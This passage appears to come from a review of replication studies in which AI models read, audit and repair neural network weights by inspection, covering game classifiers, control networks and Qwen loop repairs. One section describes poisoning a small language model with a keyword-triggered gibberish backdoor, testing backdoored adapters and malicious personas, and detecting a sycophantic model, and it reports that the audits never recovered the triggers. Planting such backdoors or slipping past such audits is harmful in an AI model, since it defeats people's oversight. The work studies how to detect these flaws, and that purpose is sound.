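Other wrong answers were also familiar datasets. Claude named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, with 45 to 60 per cent confidence. Those networks were only 53 to 58 per cent accurate, so there may have been little to read in their weights. But Claude also misread a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, describing the images as animal photographs. It noticed a feature for dark green that favoured output 4, which stood for trees, and called that output "frog".

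The shuffled control gave a milder result. Claude reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, and offered CIFAR-10 as a "best guess" with 45 per cent confidence. Under Ahmed's rules, any answer below 50 per cent was a pass. The drop from 90 per cent shows that the arrangement of the weights affected Claude's confidence, though Claude didn't notice that they were shuffled.

Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the one with reordered labels. The prompt for that condition asked for the name of a well-known dataset if one seemed to fit. The layout doesn't explain everything either, since the networks for Japanese characters and for CIFAR-10 had the same layout but got different answers.

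### Finding mechanisms and guessing tasks

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first attempt at each experiment but did not deposit them outside the project. Kundu usually made three to five attempts per network.

The contrast is clearest in the small language models. As in the original study, the three models were trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and Claude received only their middle layers. Claude could use Python to calculate with the weights but could not run the models. In all 15 runs, its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had identified by running the full model. The lists sometimes included extra heads, but every head Claude named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out.

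When asked for the language, Claude said "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it could identify the language. It estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 different characters and the others 26 to 38. The higher count fits code well, but Claude argued that the pattern was wrong for source code. It never considered romanised Japanese.

Another experiment shows that a network's layout can strongly influence the answer. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same layout. Kundu had mistakenly used the normal layout of one of the tasks, landing a spacecraft in the game LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then used a different layout, which turned out to match a lesser-known benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark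 in 21 of 28 attempts.

In the second version, Claude was right in all seven replies that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. The weights contained enough information in at least some cases, but Claude usually stopped once it found a benchmark that fitted the layout. The untrained control didn't reveal this problem. Claude correctly identified all 10 untrained networks in the study, including six from this experiment.

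Kundu's Atari networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a picture of the game. Claude named the game correctly in 14 of 20 attempts, including most attempts on three of the four games. It worked out which bytes the network used by finding those with the largest weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then identified what those bytes meant by matching them to published memory maps that it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but knew no map that fitted them, and it got all five attempts wrong.

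Reordering the hidden units made little difference, with six of eight attempts correct. Kundu later concluded that this control was close to trivial for a model that reads networks row by row.

### Where things are on the board

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the original four games in all 12 attempts. With shuffled weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance. This rules out guessing from the prompt, but the models may have been reading only the first layer's map of the board.

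To test this, the researchers trained networks on three other games and showed each network to Astra three times. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which it can't have got from general knowledge of the game.

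But Astra thought that the player collected a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the hit action. It made similar mistakes on the other two games, which the researchers had designed. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a moving target, but it never noticed that the target was firing the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times. In the other, the player stays on the middle row and shoots up and down. Astra worked this out in one of its three replies, from the strong weights on "up" and "down". In the other two, it said the player caught the targets.

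These errors fit Goedecke's explanation that the first layer records where things appear. They also matter for auditing, because an auditor needs to know what an action does, which a map of the board doesn't show.

Goworek and colleagues tested other models on the original games. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B, which Willison had reported could do the task on a laptop, was right in 50 of 132 attempts, or 38 per cent, compared with 15 per cent on shuffled networks. It does read something from the weights, but a single correct answer is weak evidence of that.

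### Audits without running the model

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find hidden behaviour. They trained two small language models, each with 190 million weights, and poisoned one so that it would write gibberish after a particular keyword. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned. Astra could open files of weights and take notes but could not run code.

When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts. It pointed to certain very rare tokens, which did have trained weights in the poisoned model but still had random-looking ones in the clean model. Astra took those tokens to be the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. Astra had also found a real pattern in Ahmed's classifiers and misinterpreted it.

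In a harder version, the researchers took the clean model and added the poison through a little extra training at the end. Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six. It usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

Goworek and colleagues also tested adapters. Astra distinguished malicious personas, such as one that always lied, from harmless ones in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would rarely do so well, but the attempts were not independent because they all used the same four adapters. Astra did no better than chance at picking which of two adapters contained a backdoor. It never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these audits, even when it picked the right model.

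These tests were easier than a real audit in one respect. Astra always had two candidates and the information that exactly one was bad. Without a clean model for comparison, it might not have identified trained weights on a rare token as unusual.

Kundu's test of sycophancy had a better result. Claude compared pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat an answer the user suggested. It picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts from the weights alone, which Astra had never managed.

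However, Kundu gave Claude the models' vocabulary and embedding (the table that converts tokens into activations). This let Claude calculate which heads copied answer labels such as A, B, C and D, and it reasoned that a sycophantic model must copy the user's letter. Without the embedding, Claude could have seen that a head copied something, but not which tokens it copied. About half of the multiple-choice training questions used those letters, which probably made the difference between the models easier to see.

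The six attempts also covered only three pairs of models. Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the evidence is closer to three correct answers than to six. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it was again right six times, and the heads it named in those attempts passed Kundu's check on new prompts.

### Repairs that work in different ways

Kundu's results make it less certain that Astra understood something about the network when it repaired a simulated car in the original study. One network had to swing a car back and forth in a valley to build up speed, but it always pushed right and never reached the flag. Each of Claude's five edits raised its success rate to at least 99.9 per cent. Another network made a spacecraft hover instead of landing it, and the best of five edits raised its success rate from 0 to 85.6 per cent.

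Claude diagnosed both faults correctly, but all 10 edits wrote a known control rule into a few hidden units. Nine edits disconnected the trained units, and the tenth made the new rule strong enough to override them. This kind of repair requires a correct diagnosis of the fault, but not an understanding of how the rest of the network works.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a study in which Lehmann asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to repair trained game networks. Astra rebuilt the strategy and Claude made small edits, whereas in Kundu's experiments Claude did most of the rebuilding. Whether a model rebuilds or makes small edits therefore seems to depend on the task or the prompt, not just on the model.

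Kundu repeated the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the same benchmarks and sampling settings as the original study. Claude raised the MATH-500 score more than Astra had, but with a different edit. Astra had removed a direction from two middle layers, while Claude changed the last step, in which the model scores every possible next token. Claude reduced all the scores, lowered those for "Wait" further, and raised the score for the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

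Reducing every score makes the output more random, exactly as raising the temperature does. A model with temperature T chooses a token with score z with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Multiplying every score by s gives

e^(sz/T) = e^(z/(T/s))

which is the result for temperature T/s. Kundu ran Qwen at 0.6. In two of the three runs, Claude chose s = 0.6, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is normally 5.3 times as likely as the second, but only 2.7 times as likely after the edit. More randomness makes it easier for the model to escape a loop. (The edit also strengthens a separate penalty on tokens that the model has already used.)

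To measure this effect, Kundu tested the temperature part of each edit separately.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude's edit, 10 passes | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude's edit, 25 passes | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% |
| Claude's edit, 50 passes | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
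| Temperature part of the 50-pass edit | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

The temperature change accounts for 28 per cent of the 50-pass gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. A user could get this part of the gain by changing the temperature setting. The changes to particular tokens account for the rest.

Every MATH-500 answer that the original Qwen finished was correct, which again suggests that the repair only removed an obstacle. Like Astra, Claude found no edit that improved Gemma 3 270M.

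*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports a third way to stop the loops. Its edit adds a nearly constant vector in the first three layers by changing 4,096 weights. Ordinary gradient descent found the edit in nine minutes on one graphics processor, using 7,111 of Qwen's own answers. At least three different edits, in the early, middle and final layers, therefore stop the loops, so an edit that works doesn't show that the editor found the original cause.

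Some evidence does support Astra's account, though. The paper measured how closely Qwen's activations lined up with the direction that Astra had blamed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In looping answers, Astra's edit reduced the alignment from about 0.21 to 0.07 in layer 15 and from about 0.24 to 0.10 in layer 19, as Astra intended. But the edit rarely ended the loops within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so its benefit depends on the much longer limit in the original tests.

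### Reading a network that a model has written

Goworek and colleagues also repeated the writing experiments. Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original study. Its networks for a mirrored version and an upside-down version of the game, which exist nowhere else, averaged 515, so Astra can't simply have remembered a network for Breakout.

The researchers then gave one of these networks to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is the most complete reading of a network in any of these studies.

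The network was also unusually easy to read because, like the Breakout network in the original study, it consisted mostly of zeros. Training with PPO, by contrast, gives nearly every weight a small nonzero value. The result shows that models can recover a program from weights when someone has put one there, as the decompilers for Tracr networks did.

Written networks do worse when there is no short program to write. Astra's networks recognised about 50 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 per cent, and training the same kind of network gives 97 per cent. Even for games, ordinary code may be the better choice. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), Python players took 0.8 milliseconds per call and networks took about 36. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026)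 let three language models choose what to build for answering science questions, and all three wrote searchable tables of facts.

### How large a network can a model read unaided?

The most direct estimate comes from Liu and Yang. According to Oksanen, they found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Both sizes are tiny compared with a useful language model.

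Astra succeeded with 17,253 weights in the game experiments, which seems to conflict with Liu and Yang's limit, but Astra could name those games from the layout of the first layer without following the whole calculation. The first version of Kundu's control networks had about 1,500 weights, yet Claude was right in only 7 of 20 attempts. Whether a model can read a network therefore depends on the question and on how the network arranges the answer, as well as on the number of weights. Liu and Yang's limit would fit this explanation if their questions required following more of the calculation, but Oksanen's summary doesn't say what they asked.

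Oksanen's own experiment used a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly described how its units worked together, and the control laws they stated matched measurements of the network. The prompt had given them the equations for the tractor's motion and the meaning of every input and output. Even so, Claude Fable only occasionally managed to repair the network when it could not test its edits in a simulator.

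### Which comparisons are fair

Several results seem to show that one model reads weights better than the other, but most of the studies changed more than the model.

| Test | Astra in the original study | Claude Opus 5.5 | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 (Goworek and colleagues); 14 of 20 (Kundu) | Kundu's networks read memory bytes, not a labelled board |
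| Name the shape that a diffusion model draws | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 (Goworek and colleagues); 9 of 15 (Kundu) | Kundu used different networks |
| Name the training language | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 (Kundu) | Different networks, similar set-up |
| Pick the sycophantic model from weights | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 (Kundu) | Different models; Kundu supplied the embedding |
| Repair Qwen with 50 passes | 48.1% on MATH-500 | 58.1% on MATH-500 (Kundu) | Kundu also supplied average activations |

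For games, the fairest comparison is by Goworek and colleagues, who gave Astra and Claude the same networks and found that they did equally well. Claude's lower score in Kundu's study must therefore come mainly from the harder input. The same reasoning applies to shapes. In the Turing Institute's test, Astra was right 9 times out of 9 and Claude 8 out of 9, whereas in Kundu's study Claude described every circle network as one that drew handwritten digits.

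The Qwen repairs are also close to a fair comparison, because both studies edited and tested the same model in the same way. But each number of passes was run only once. Kundu's practice tool also gave Claude average activations from answers that looped and answers that finished, which the original study doesn't mention giving to Astra. The sycophancy results can't show which model is better, because Claude had information that Astra may have lacked.

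The difference on training language is harder to explain. Both studies used four-layer middle sections from models trained on the same three kinds of text, and both let the reader calculate in Python. Astra may be better at this task, or Kundu's networks may have been harder to tell apart. Giving both readers the same three networks would show which explanation is right.
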